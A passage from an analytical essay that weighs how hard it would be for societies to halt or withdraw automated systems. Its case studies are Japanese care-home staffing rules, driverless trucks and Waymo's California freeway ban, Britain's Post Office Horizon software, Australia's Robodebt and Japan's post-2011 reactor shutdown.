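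The August briefing includes a survey of 479 homes that had not applied, of which only 6.5% were considering it. The most common reason for not applying, given by 39.0%, was the difficulty of using several technologies together, but almost as many (38.2%) did not intend to run with fewer staff. The homes that did apply may be unusually good employers. Eight of them reported average overtime of 1.33 hours a month, compared with 6.80 in a national survey of care work, and their staff took more paid leave. Their results may not hold for an operator that mainly wants to save money.

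The exception may soon become more attractive. In February 2026 the government's regulatory reform council asked the ministry to test machines that reduce direct care, such as special showers and beds that turn residents automatically. The present rule requires direct care to take up a larger share of working time, so these machines can count against a home. If the tests go well, the council wants the ministry to reconsider that requirement by fiscal 2029 and change it in the first half of fiscal 2030.

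Extending the exception to machines that do physical care would make a halt harder than the present exception does. Sensors and record software mostly save staff walking and paperwork, which they can take up again. If a machine that turns residents in bed justified a smaller staff, switching it off would leave too few people to turn residents during the night, and that task can't be put off until morning.

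### How quickly payments can spread a technology

The slow uptake so far is a poor guide to the future, because the government can raise it with financial incentives. It recently did this for software that care managers, who arrange each client's services, use to exchange care plans with the companies that provide those services. Many offices used to exchange these plans every month by fax, post or hand.

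The government first made the software free, and the share of providers with a licence rose from 5.3% to 9.3% between May and November 2025. In December the ministry announced wage subsidies that required providers to join the system, and from June 2026 new fee rules also required them to exchange data through it. Under these payment conditions, the share rose faster, from 10.2% in December 2025 to 53.1% in July 2026.

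An office can hold a licence for the software without depending on it. In a ministry trial at nine care-management offices, average use was only about 40%, so staff still knew how to exchange plans in other ways. Returning to paper would not immediately leave anyone without care, but it would be tedious. An earlier study estimated that an office spent 52.4 hours a month sharing plans on paper and would spend 18.1 with the software.

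A similar payment rule for staffing could have more serious effects. The government already offers a weak version. One subsidy scheme, described in the health ministry's June 2026 slides, raises the public share of the cost of care technology from at least half to at least three quarters for homes that meet several conditions, including making their staffing more efficient. If the ministry tied wage subsidies to the 0.9 ratio as it tied them to the software, thousands of homes might adopt that ratio within a year or two, but finding the staff again would take much longer.

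### The national arithmetic

Prefectures expect to need 2.72 million care workers by 2040, 570,000 more than the 2.15 million Japan had in 2022. The government wants to cut working time in care by 20%. If it succeeds, 2.18 million workers could do the work of 2.72 million, so Japan could provide the care needed in 2040 with roughly its 2022 workforce.

If this worked and a fault then forced every home and care service to stop using the technology, the whole gap would reopen at once. Japan would be short of 570,000 workers, and the workers it had would cover 79% of the work.

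A pause in AI development would have a much slower effect than a complete withdrawal, because existing machines would stay in use. If the staffing gap grows evenly over the 18 years from 2022 to 2040, it widens by about 32,000 workers a year. If a pause stopped all further labor savings, a one-year pause would leave Japan 32,000 workers short, and a five-year pause would leave it 160,000 short, or about 6% of the number needed in 2040. A pause would have to last 18 years to cause as large a shortage as a complete withdrawal.

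Several assumptions make these figures rough:

- The calculation holds the workforce at 2.15 million, but the ministry's latest count is about 2.126 million. If it keeps falling, both kinds of halt become harder.
- Technology may fill only part of the gap, in which case a withdrawal would reopen only that part.
- Homes may keep their staff and use the time they save in other ways, in which case a withdrawal would cost much less.
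- During a pause, homes could go on buying existing sensors and software, so the annual shortage would probably be below 32,000.
- Demand does not grow evenly. Prefectures expected it to reach 2.40 million in fiscal 2026 and to grow by only about 23,000 a year after that.
- The figures count people, many of them part-time, and include home-visit services, only 3.1% of which use monitoring devices.

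The official "need" is also a planning estimate. If the workforce has not grown since the latest count, Japan is already about 11% short of the 2026 figure. Care has become harder to get and staff are overstretched, but the system still runs. A 21% shortage after a withdrawal would be nearly twice as large and would come without warning.

The ministry also has a 2040 target of 33.2% for "flexible staffing" in three types of home, up from 1.3% in 2026 and 8.1% in 2029. It defines this figure as the change in staffing since the 2023 survey, not the share of homes using the exception, and gives the starting point as residents per worker. The target therefore probably means that each worker would look after a third more residents, so a home would need about 25% fewer staff for the same number of people.

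| Type of home | Residents per worker, 2023 | With a 33.2% increase |
|---|---|---|
| Special nursing homes | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Geriatric health facilities | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Specified facilities | 2.6 | 3.5 |

If the increase were the same everywhere, specified facilities would exceed the exception's limit of 3.33, and the government would have to relax the rule again. The other two types would stay below three residents per worker, so they could lose a quarter of their staff per resident without using any exception to the ordinary daytime rule or having to show that the machines made up for the loss.

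The Digital Agency's *Productivity Improvement Dashboard for Nursing Care Settings*, updated on 30 November 2026, uses this ratio as the government's measure of what productivity efforts have achieved. A region scores better when its homes manage with fewer staff, whether or not they could cope without the technology.

### Proposals for 2027

The government will next revise care fees and many of the related rules in fiscal 2027. In the autumn of 2026 the ministry proposed letting one night worker look after two units of a dementia group home, instead of the usual minimum of one worker per unit, if the units are next to each other on the same floor and other conditions are met. Some members of the ministry's fee committee objected, according to 介護ニュースJoint's *認知症グループホーム、2ユニット1人夜勤を可能に 厚労省提案 安全確保など条件 審議会では反対意見も*. A home that relied on sensors to make this arrangement safe would have to double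 its night staff if it lost them, compared with an 11% increase in the 60-resident example.

More changes to night work may follow. In August, officials asked the committee what else the ministry should do for homes that use night sensors. They cited a trial in which staff at special nursing homes spent about 100 fewer minutes per ten-hour night on direct care and rounds. The trial included only about a dozen workers at those homes.

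When the committee approved the 2024 exception, it asked the ministry to check whether safety, quality or workloads got worse after homes reduced their staff, and to interview workers about whether anyone had listened to them. It also wanted separate trials for each type of home before the ministry extended the exception. *公平な介護保険を* (しんぶん赤旗, 2026), an article in the Communist Party's newspaper, reports that expert witnesses at an upper-house hearing in June 2026 warned that looser staffing rules would put more strain on workers. Neither the committee's nor the witnesses' recorded concerns deal directly with a recall, but workers who are already under strain have less capacity to take over from a machine.

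Care operators mainly want more money. In *基本報酬増求める声 介護報酬改定に向け関係団体と意見交換* (福祉新聞, 2026), an association of welfare corporations reported that about half the special nursing homes in its survey were losing money. It asked for higher basic fees and a new technology bonus between the existing 10-point and 100-point bonuses. A home that is losing money has a reason to use any time it saves to cut wage costs.

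The strongest pressure to cut staff comes from the council that advises the finance minister on public spending. On 20 November 2026 it told the minister that surveys had found no statistically significant link between care technology and higher productivity or wages (*介護報酬改定で実態に応じた適正化を 財政審が建議*, 福祉新聞, 2026). One likely reason is that homes lose certain bonuses if they reduce their staff, so they buy the technology and keep the same staff. The council wants to lower those bonuses and relax their conditions while maintaining the quality of care.

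If that explanation is right, the bonuses fund a fallback, though nobody designed them for that purpose. A home that keeps 20 workers when its sensors would allow 18 looks inefficient, but it would still have the two extra workers if the sensors were recalled.

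## Driverless trucks and taxis: Japan's driver shortage and Waymo's freeway suspension

Japan's automated trucks still carry a driver, who plays the same role as those two extra care workers. If the driving software had a dangerous fault today, drivers could switch it off and drive the rest of the way to Osaka themselves. Several companies hope to run trucks with nobody on board from about fiscal 2027. After some years of that, a halt would depend on finding drivers, and Japan is already short of them.

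### The overtime cap and the 34% forecast

Japanese truck drivers long had no effective limit on overtime, and many drove around the clock to supplement their meagre pay, as Hiyama (2024) reported in *New rules drive struggling trucking sector to the edge*. Since April 2024 the law has limited them to 960 hours of overtime a year. That averages 80 hours a month, which is Japan's "karoshi line", the level associated with a higher risk of death from overwork. Before the change, about 30% of firms in a trucking association survey had drivers who exceeded 960 hours, as did about half of those in long-distance transport, according to Asia News Network's *New overtime restrictions loom over Japan's logistics industry*.

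If each driver works fewer hours, trucks move less freight unless something else changes. A government study group estimated that truck capacity would fall 14% short in 2024 and 34% short in 2030 if nobody took countermeasures, according to FPCJ, a press centre for foreign journalists in Japan. Asia News Network gives the 2024 shortage as 14.2%, or 400 million tons below the fiscal 2019 level. On the same base, 34% would be roughly 950 million tons a year. The 34% figure assumes that shippers, trucking firms and the government all do nothing for six years, though it is often repeated as a prediction.

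There is less evidence about what has happened since the cap took effect. Six months in, trucking firms and experts told Hiyama that it was crippling the sector and might raise consumer prices. Firms that have to pay for extra rest breaks have a financial reason to complain, and their accounts do not measure how many loads failed to move. Hiyama's report, carried by The Japan Times (2024), also follows Fujio Uemura, who had driven 1,000 kilometres from southern Japan to Tokyo with fresh fish. Uemura, who was 59 and will be 70 in 2035, said that long hours didn't bother him.

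### Automated trucks between Tokyo and Osaka

Engineers grade driving automation by level. At Level 2, the software steers, brakes and accelerates, but a driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. A Level 4 vehicle needs no driver on the roads and in the conditions it was built for, such as an expressway in ordinary weather.

The Japanese company T2 has used Level 2 trucks to carry paying customers' goods between the Tokyo and Osaka regions since 2025. It had 17 customers by June 2026 and wants to start Level 4 services from fiscal 2027, according to Washinmura's *T2 Achieves Japan's First Automated Toll Gate Passage by Autonomous Truck* (2026). One customer is the chemical maker Toray, which sends plastic resin from its plant in Chiba to a warehouse in Osaka prefecture. The automated service covers about 440 of the 520 kilometres, all on expressways, according to ChemXplore's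 *Toray and T2 commercialize autonomous petrochemical trucking*. Washinmura's *AI News NQ Analysis* (2026) reports that T2's transfer hub near Osaka has room for only eight trucks, so the fleet is probably still small.

Other projects are at a similar or earlier stage. In February 2026, the software developer TIER IV, the delivery company Yamato and the truck maker Mitsubishi Fuso ran a semi-trailer carrying customers' freight between Tokyo and Osaka. It made two round trips, using automation for about 100 of the 500 kilometres each way, according to Logistics Manager's *Autonomous trucking trial completed in Japan*. A driver stayed in the cab throughout, according to the trade site EVMagz. Isuzu plans to launch a Level 4 truck by March 2028 with the American software company Applied Intuition, and the two already have trucks on a commercial route.

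If a Level 4 truck carried 10 tons each way on one round trip a day, 300 days a year, it would move 6,000 tons a year. A hundred such trucks would move 600,000 tons, less than 0.1% of the 950-million-ton gap. Japan's target of 10,000 autonomous vehicles by fiscal 2030 is for public transport. Even if the country also had 10,000 driverless trucks, they would move 60 million tons a year, about 6% of the gap.

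Tonnage understates the trucks' contribution because they carry each ton 500 kilometres. If the average ton in the shortfall travels 100 kilometres, the same 10,000 trucks would cover about 30% of the missing ton-kilometres. A driver who drives the route one way per shift, 240 shifts a year, makes 240 trips, while a truck makes 600. Each truck would therefore do the work of 2.5 drivers, and the fleet would do the work of 25,000.

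For now, withdrawing the trucks would have almost no effect on Japanese freight, since every Level 2 truck already has a driver. A pause that covered driving software would delay the Level 4 services, but by the arithmetic above a delay of a year or two would make little difference to the national total.

### California takes Waymo off the freeway

No country has yet had to halt a large driverless freight service, but California has halted driverless taxis on its freeways. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began offering passengers freeway trips there in November 2025. On 18 May 2026 some of its cars drove into active construction zones. The company paused freeway rides nationwide, and in June it recalled thousands of cars for a software fix. Federal regulators had counted 13 cases of its cars driving into construction zones in Phoenix and San Francisco in April and May, according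 to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). Freeway rides returned gradually from late July.

The problem continued after the fix. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed stretch of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo updated its software that day to keep cars away from closed lanes, but a few days later three more drove into coned-off lanes, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. The recall documents list eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo says none of them caused a collision or an injury.

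California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order became public on 17 November (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order did not apply. Two days later it filed a recall covering all 4,488 of its cars. At the end of November it still had no lasting remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The DMV has set no date for lifting the ban, and first wants Waymo to show that the cars can deal with construction zones and emergency vehicles.

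Most of Waymo's service continued. The company was still giving more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), and it kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. It had offered freeway rides in only five of its operating areas. The clearest loss to passengers was the trip to San Francisco's airport, which the order blocked, according to the local site Focal News in *California DMV Suspends Waymo Freeway Service, Citing 'Imminent Hazard'* (2026).

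The earlier pause did no lasting damage to demand. In September, after freeway rides had begun to return, Waymo gave 1,528,823 rides in California, its busiest month there (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Demand had been sluggish over the summer, and the freeway pause may have contributed, but its effect can't be separated from other causes using monthly totals.

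A halt like this creates a safety risk if passengers go back to human drivers. Waymo calculates that over 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that such figures are hard to interpret because the software keeps changing. Waymo's figure also averages all its driving, whereas the DMV was worried about people working in closed lanes. In Japan, the comparison would be with whoever took over the trucks, possibly tired drivers working beyond the present overtime limit.

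### The suspension of Cruise in 2023

Three years earlier the DMV had imposed a broader halt on Cruise, a rival robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023 a Cruise car was involved in a collision in San Francisco that seriously injured a pedestrian. On 24 October the DMV suspended the company's permits to carry passengers without a driver and to test without one, partly because Cruise had failed to disclose full details of the collision, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*. The agency said in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) that the suspension took effect immediately and had no set end.

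Cruise could still run its cars with a human safety driver. Its permit had originally covered 300 driverless cars in San Francisco, but the DMV halved that number in August after one of them hit a fire engine, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023). The suspension therefore removed at most about 150 driverless cars from the city's streets. Waymo's fleet in November 2026 was about 30 times as large, though spread over many cities, and the DMV chose to restrict Waymo's cars to ordinary streets rather than withdraw them completely.

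The size of the fleet may have influenced that choice, but the two companies' faults also differed. Waymo's problem was largely confined to one kind of road. In Cruise's case, the DMV had also lost confidence in what the company told it, and limiting which roads its cars could use would not have solved that.

### The same halt on a Japanese trunk route in 2035

California's regulators had an easy decision in one respect, because passengers could take a taxi, drive themselves or accept a slower route, and the suspended service was too new for anyone to have reorganised their life around it. Suspending driverless freight between Tokyo and Osaka in 2035 could be much harder, if Level 4 trucks arrive on schedule and become widespread.

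Restricting the trucks by road type would help little, because the software drives the expressway part of the trip. On Toray's route, a ban like California's would cover about 85% of the distance. Drivers could still run the short legs at either end, but those legs would no longer be connected. Even a ban on one stretch in the middle could stop through traffic unless the trucks could divert or a driver could climb in. California's new regulations, which also authorise driverless trucks, let local emergency officials order automated vehicles out of an area during an incident, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Taxis can avoid a closed neighbourhood more easily than trucks on a trunk route can avoid a closed expressway.

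Human drivers from the local legs would be the obvious replacement. They would still have their licences and skill, so each person's output without the system (h in the coverage formula) would stay close to 1. But a driver sent to Osaka for the night can't also collect goods around Tokyo in the morning. The trucks would also have to be drivable, and manufacturers might remove the cab to save weight once no one sits in it.

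Shippers could not simply switch to another company either. T2's 17 customers all rely on one developer's software, and a serious fault would stop all of their automated trucks at once, much as Waymo's recall covered its whole fleet. Rival trucking firms would be looking for the same drivers.

Suppose the freight on such a route needs the work of 100 drivers. Forty drivers do part of it, and 24 driverless trucks, each doing the work of 2.5 drivers, do the rest. Withdrawing the trucks would cut coverage to 40% on the first night. The government could then let drivers work 10% more hours, which would raise coverage to 44%. A driver already at the cap would work about 25 extra hours a month, which might be tolerable for a fortnight but would take overtime to around 105 hours, well past the karoshi line.

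Waymo's experience suggests planning for a longer pause. Its first freeway pause lasted about two months, and the corrected software then failed in much the same way.

### Trains, fuller trucks and better pay

Japan can move more freight with the drivers it has, and some ways of doing so would also make a halt easier. One is to send fuller trucks. Over 20 years, the number of shipments in Japan nearly doubled while the average shipment halved in size, according to the World Economic Forum's *How an automated highway could help Japan's logistics industry* (2024). Companies can reverse some of that by sharing trucks or accepting deliveries every second day. If trucks on the route in the example run 60% full and sharing raises this to 75%, the same goods need only 80 drivers' work. With the extra overtime, coverage after the halt would be 55%.

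Trains and ships carry much more per crew member than trucks do. About 90% of Japan's goods go by road. Doubling the 10% that goes by other means would take over about 11% of what trucks now carry, roughly a third of the forecast 34% gap. It would take years to build the terminals and find the trains and ships, and most loads would still need a truck at each end. If rail could take another 10 drivers' work from the example route at short notice, coverage would reach about 68%. That requires spare room on trains on the night of the halt, which the railway won't have if it has already filled its wagons to relieve the ordinary driver shortage.

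The government's February 2024 plan included a 10% rise in drivers' wages that fiscal year and 125 fewer hours a year of loading and waiting per driver, according to Arab News (2024). Those hours are about 4% of the working year of a driver at the overtime cap. The December 2026 action plan also aims to cut time spent on loading and similar tasks. Higher pay would help most with a halt if it kept drivers who would otherwise leave, because it can't bring in experienced drivers immediately.

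Customers will pay for some of this in any case. The Nomura Research Institute expects shippers' transport costs to rise 34% between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2030, Nordot reported (the match with the capacity forecast is a coincidence). Higher costs give companies a reason to combine loads and wait longer for them, but also to buy driverless trucks. A shipper that compares only the cost per ton will overlook the value of a driver who could take over during a recall.

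In the example, about a third of the work would still not get done even after all these measures, and someone would have to decide which goods travel first. Uemura's fish can't wait in a warehouse, but Toray's resin probably can for a while, if the factories that use it hold some stock.

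## Public offices: Japan's shrinking town halls and Britain's Horizon system

Halting an AI system may be hard even in public offices, where delays often do little harm, as when a residence certificate arrives a week late. Britain's Post Office has wanted to change the supplier of its branch software, Horizon, since 2012. In 2019 a court found that faults in Horizon had produced false shortfalls in branch accounts, yet the branches were still using it in late 2026.

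### A town hall with half the staff

In July 2018 a study group at Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which oversees local government, published its plan for the municipalities of 2040. The group wanted them to be able to carry out their proper functions even with half their usual staff. This was a design standard for town halls, and the group did not forecast or propose halving the staff. Under the plan, AI and robots would do all the clerical work they could, leaving staff to handle planning, direct services to residents and other work that only people can do.

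The group's reason was the falling supply of young workers. Japan had 2.0 to 2.1 million births a year in the baby boom of the early 1970s, 950,000 in 2017 and, according to a 2025 interior ministry paper, 690,000 in 2024. Children born in 2024 will be looking for their first jobs in the 2040s. The smallest municipalities face the worst shortages. The study group expected 28 municipalities to have fewer than 500 residents by 2040, up from seven before the mergers of the 2000s, and thought they would struggle to find enough staff to keep a town hall open.

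So far, staff numbers have not fallen in step with births. Local governments employed 2,811,749 people in April 2024, including police and firefighters, according to the interior ministry's slides on local public servants. That was 10,153 more than a year earlier, partly because of a later retirement age. The total fell from 1994 to 2016 and has since stayed level or risen slightly. Councils have added staff in disaster planning, child protection and welfare, where the work has grown. To halve the 2024 workforce by 2040, they would have to cut staff by more than 4% a year.

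Town halls have been slow to adopt AI as well. In a survey by the ministry, about nine in ten prefectures and large cities had introduced generative AI by the end of 2024, but only about three in ten other municipalities had. Most town halls could switch it off and write their own letters. That could become harder in the 2030s, when councils that already attract fewer applicants per post than they used to may stop trying to fill some jobs.

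If a town hall met the 2018 standard by halving its staff, 50 people would be doing the work of 100. Without the AI, they could do at most half of that work, and less if they had lost the paper procedures. Those procedures may disappear early. In the interior ministry's *2040年頃までに実現すべき姿等* (2019), the record of a follow-up group on standard systems and AI, some members urged offices to go paperless as quickly as possible.

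The study group also wanted municipalities to share specialists, including people who can install and run AI. A small town would get access to an expert it could never hire alone, but it could not count on that expert during a national halt to AI.

### Shared software for 1,700 municipalities

Each municipality used to order its own software and adapt it to local habits. The study group thought this wasteful and suggested a law that would set a deadline for ending it. The law, passed in 2021, requires municipalities to move 20 core functions, such as the resident register, local taxes and child allowances, to software that meets national specifications.

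The government wanted the move finished by March 2026. By early 2025 officials expected about 3,000 systems, in nearly a third of local authorities, to miss the date, largely because the software firms did not have enough engineers to move everyone at once. The coverage formula includes the clerks who could do the work by hand, but not the engineers a town needs to replace a faulty system.

Common specifications should make a halt easier. A clerk borrowed from the next town will know the forms and screens, which adds to the reserve of staff, and a town can move its data to a rival supplier's product with less rebuilding. But one fault could stop many towns at once, a risk shared by Japan's planned national robot model. The change probably helps on balance if several suppliers stay in the market. Britain's experience with a single supplier is the main reason to think so.

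### How Horizon's faults became criminal convictions

Horizon is accounting software, not AI. It records what customers buy, pay in and withdraw at the post office counter, and it keeps each branch's accounts, which used to be on paper. The supplier was ICL, a British company that the Japanese firm Fujitsu partly owned and later absorbed. The government-owned Post Office ran pilots from 1996 and began the main introduction in 1999 (House of Lords Library, 2024). Independent postmasters and franchise companies ran 11,567 of the 11,684 branches in 2023. For years, the Post Office pursued postmasters personally for money that Horizon showed as missing.

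Some of that money had never been missing. A system like Horizon has to keep the records at the counter consistent with the central accounts. *What went wrong with Horizon* (2021), an article on the computer security blog Bentham's Gaze, describes a fault that could prevent this. When a postmaster moved an unexplained difference into a holding account, the branch and the Post Office could end up with different figures for the same money. Fujitsu also had a tool for inserting a correcting transaction into a branch's records, and it admitted using it once.

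Between 1999 and 2015 the Post Office prosecuted about 700 sub-postmasters for theft, fraud and false accounting, according to the BBC's *Post Office paid £600m to continue using Horizon*. The Post Office did not own Horizon's core code and could not inspect the part that processed transactions, so it accepted Fujitsu's assurances that the system worked.

The Post Office also had its own warnings. In 2003 a court-appointed expert found problems with Horizon at a branch in Lancashire. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained* recounts that the Post Office paid the postmaster off and made her sign a non-disclosure agreement. So for most of Horizon's first two decades, the Post Office's denial of any fault was the obstacle to halting the system.

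More than 500 postmasters, led by Alan Bates, sued. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused discrepancies in branch accounts. It found the early versions unreliable but accepted that the latest one was "relatively robust". The judge was deciding what had caused the losses and did not order anyone to replace the software.

A public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams followed. It published the first volume of its report, on the harm to postmasters and their compensation, in July 2025. Courts overturned 111 of the convictions one by one. In May 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more at once, because in many cases the evidence was gone or the people convicted could not face another legal fight. By October 2026 the authorities had settled 87% of compensation claims and paid more than £1.7 billion, according to *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026).

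### Fourteen years of trying to replace it

The Post Office began looking for another supplier in 2012. It hired IBM to build a replacement, but that project failed in 2016 at a cost of £40 million. The Post Office then extended Fujitsu's contract by at least four years for £107 million. It later tried to move Horizon from Fujitsu's data centres to Amazon's cloud, but gave up. Two more years with Fujitsu cost over £95 million, as King reported in *Post Office paid Fujitsu £95m to extend Horizon*. Staying in the old data centres also meant refurbishing them, which cost £36 million according to The Stack, a technology news site.

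Next the Post Office tried to write its own system, New Branch IT. Its former transformation chief, Chris Brocklesby, told the inquiry that, if everything went to plan, the first branches could get it in June 2026 at the earliest and Horizon would be switched off at the end of 2028. Government reviewers had given the project their worst rating, red. Board minutes quoted in Computer Weekly's *Can the Post Office project to replace Horizon be rescued* show Brocklesby dismissing the rating because the reviewers "were not system building experts". The Post Office dropped the plan on 21 January 2025, according to its response to an information request. It wrote in another response, *Freedom of Information Request* (2025), that it had reused or would reuse significant parts of the work.

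A month later a business minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, told the House of Lords that the only way to remove Fujitsu immediately "would be to shut down all local post offices" (Parallel Parliament, *Post Office Horizon Compensation Scheme*, 2025). She was defending her own government's choice to keep Fujitsu, but the Post Office's record since 2012 shows that it had no other system ready, which supports her main point.

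The Post Office now plans to replace Horizon with bought-in software. In 2025 it invited bids for a new till system, under a contract worth an estimated £410 million over ten years. It chose two suppliers in May 2026, according to its *Horizon Replacement Programme*. One of them, the consultancy Accenture, will first take over running Horizon from Fujitsu, under a contract that the Post Office announced in June it had signed. By August the Post Office had signed the remaining contracts, with OneView Commerce and Escher, but was still working out the timetable, according to *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*.

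Fujitsu's contract runs to 31 March 2027, and the Post Office may need the company for another 6 to 12 months after that. Horizon will stay in use after Fujitsu leaves, and Accenture will look after it. In a statement carried by Westminster Brief's *Post Office Green Paper*, ministers describe a programme to move away from Fujitsu and ultimately replace Horizon "within the next five years". If the programme takes all of that time, the software will still be in use around 2031, about twelve years after the judgment.

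Postmasters still find discrepancies they can't explain. In a 2024 survey of 1,015 of them for the inquiry, seven in ten had found at least one since January 2020. Either a clerk's mistake or a software bug can cause such a discrepancy, so the survey does not measure how faulty the software still is. But Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026* describes Horizon as still producing discrepancies.

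### What held up the replacement

Horizon is hard to replace partly for technical reasons. The Post Office's notice for its latest extension, *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025), describes Horizon as five systems in one, covering financial services, banking, government services, mail and retail. They are written in outdated versions of programming languages and built as a single block that is hard to change. According to the notice, no product on the market could do all five jobs without a lot of extra development. The Post Office had to argue this to extend the contract without a competition, so it had no reason to make a switch sound easy. Even so, the collapse of three earlier projects suggests the difficulty is real.

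The Post Office's lack of full rights to the Horizon software made the technical problem worse. In May 1999 Treasury officials warned the prime minister, Tony Blair, that ICL would not grant permanent licences for everything in the system, and that whoever owned the rights could later demand a costly settlement. Ian Makgill, a procurement specialist, told the BBC that this was the reason the Post Office could not get away from Horizon. It can't be the whole reason, because the Post Office bought some rights to the code in 2023 and more than three years later still has no replacement in its branches, though it is unclear whether those rights cover the core of the system.

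Procurement law added time and made each extension easy to justify. A competition for a new contract takes about a year. The Post Office started the latest one in summer 2025 and expected to sign in summer 2026, after the existing contract had run out, so it had to extend that contract. The regulations allowed this if changing supplier was impractical and the extension was worth less than half the original contract. The Post Office put the original value at about £847 million, so a £41 million extension was only 4.8% of it. Each extension passed because it was assessed separately, even though all the earlier changes had brought the contract to £2.479 billion, nearly three times its original value.

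Running Horizon for another year costs £41 million, or about £3,600 per branch, which is less than any replacement would cost in a single year's budget. Makgill thought that building a new system without Fujitsu's rights would have cost hundreds of millions. The Post Office has spent more than £600 million on extensions since 2012. The government has now committed up to £483 million over two years, according to the UK government's *Government response* (2026), though this also pays for branch improvements and an app.

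Staff shortages explain very little of the Horizon case. Britain's working-age population grew over these years, and the branches had people behind the counter but no way to operate without the software. A clerk can sell stamps from a drawer and write the sale in a book, but can't see a customer's bank balance or pay out a pension safely without a link to the bank. In the coverage formula, H, the number of staff, was adequate, but h, each person's output without the system, was close to zero for some of the services people most needed, so hiring would not have helped. In the care homes and on the truck route, h stayed fairly high and the danger came from a falling H.

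Demography therefore explains little of Horizon's survival, so the case is weak evidence that ageing countries in particular will be unable to halt AI. It does show that a public body can depend on faulty software for many years even when it still has all its workers.

A shrinking workforce would have made the problem worse. Suppose post offices could do everything on paper, but each transaction took 50% longer, so that h was 0.67. A fully staffed branch network would cover 67% of the work. If it had used the software to manage with 80% of those staff, it would cover 53%. It might also have trouble finding engineers for the replacement system. Accenture's plan for taking over Horizon includes bringing across "key people" as well as Fujitsu's knowledge, and people who know old programming languages eventually retire. Japan's delayed municipal systems suggest that a shortage of engineers can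 arrive well before a shortage of town hall clerks.

### Why Australia could stop Robodebt

In November 2019, a month before the Horizon judgment, Australia stopped its own faulty automated system, popularly known as Robodebt. The system, in full operation from 2016, was used to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Like Horizon, it used no AI. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's income figures usually covered a whole year, so the software divided the year's earnings by 26 and compared the result with what the person had declared.

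The method goes wrong for anyone whose income varies. Someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, earned A$13,000 in total. Averaging turns this into A$500 every fortnight, including those when the person truthfully declared no income. The person then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old.

A royal commission later found that lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging in this way did not fit the law. The government went ahead, partly because it had counted on the savings. Legal challenges in 2019 forced it to consult its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, who concluded that the debts had no proper basis. Within two months officials stopped raising debts from averaged income alone, and the Federal Court, with the government's consent, declared one woman's debt invalid.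 In May 2020 the government promised to repay about 470,000 debts, worth A$721 million.

Once ministers accepted that the scheme was unlawful, stopping it was simple because nobody needed what it produced. Benefits came from a separate system that kept running. Staff could also go back to asking employers and claimants for evidence, though far more slowly. Before the scheme, they had handled about 20,000 such cases a year. At its height, the scheme sent out about 20,000 letters a week, so by that measure staff could cover about 2% of its volume after the halt. A similar drop in nursing home care would be catastrophic, but most of the work left undone here consisted of demands that the government should never have sent. The government lost money and had to abandon some embarrassing forecasts.

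The Post Office had a similar option but took it late. It has brought no Horizon prosecutions since 2015, although its branches kept using the software. For an AI system, this would be called a rollback to a smaller range of uses. It removed the worst harm, the convictions, without closing any counters, and the Post Office could have done it in 2003, after the expert's findings in Lancashire.

A Japanese town hall could prepare for a halt by sorting its tasks along these lines. An AI system that picks out tax returns for inspection can stop tomorrow, though the town would lose some revenue. One that keeps the resident register or pays child allowances can't stop until a replacement is ready. If 20 of the 100 units of work in the half-staffed town hall are checks that can wait, its 50 people have 80 units left to do, and coverage rises from 50% to about 63%. The other 37% would include allowances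 that families are waiting for, and the town would still need a way to pay them.

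## Japan's shutdown of its nuclear reactors after 2011

Nuclear reactors supplied at least a quarter of Japan's electricity before the Fukushima accident of March 2011, and fourteen months later none was running. The country avoided a long blackout because gas and oil power stations had spare capacity and people used less electricity. This is the strongest example of an ageing country halting a technology it relied on, but Japan could replace the reactors with other machines.

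### From 54 reactors to none

Nuclear power generated 25.3% of Japan's electricity in 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Reactor restarts pivotal to Japan's energy policy, says IEA*. Its share was 29% among the ten regional utilities that supplied most homes and businesses.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami hit Japan's north-east coast. Eleven of the region's fifteen reactors shut down immediately, and the other four were already off for maintenance. Fuel then melted in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant owned by the Tokyo utility TEPCO.

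Reactors elsewhere kept running at first, but a Japanese reactor had to stop for about two months of refuelling and maintenance after every thirteen months of operation (Haarscher, Bruner and colleagues, 2014, *The Japanese Electricity System 15 months after March 11th 2011*). On 6 May 2011 the prime minister, Naoto Kan, asked another utility to suspend operations at its Hamaoka plant, which is in an earthquake-prone area. Kan called Hamaoka an exception, but prefectural governments, which could veto restarts, became more anxious about their own plants. Reactors that stopped for routine maintenance stayed off. Of Japan's 54 reactors, 22 were running in May 2011 and 16 in July. The last one stopped on 5 May 2012.

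Two reactors at the Ohi plant restarted in July 2012 and stopped again in September 2013. Japan then had no nuclear power for almost two years, until a reactor at Sendai, on the southern island of Kyushu, restarted in August 2015.

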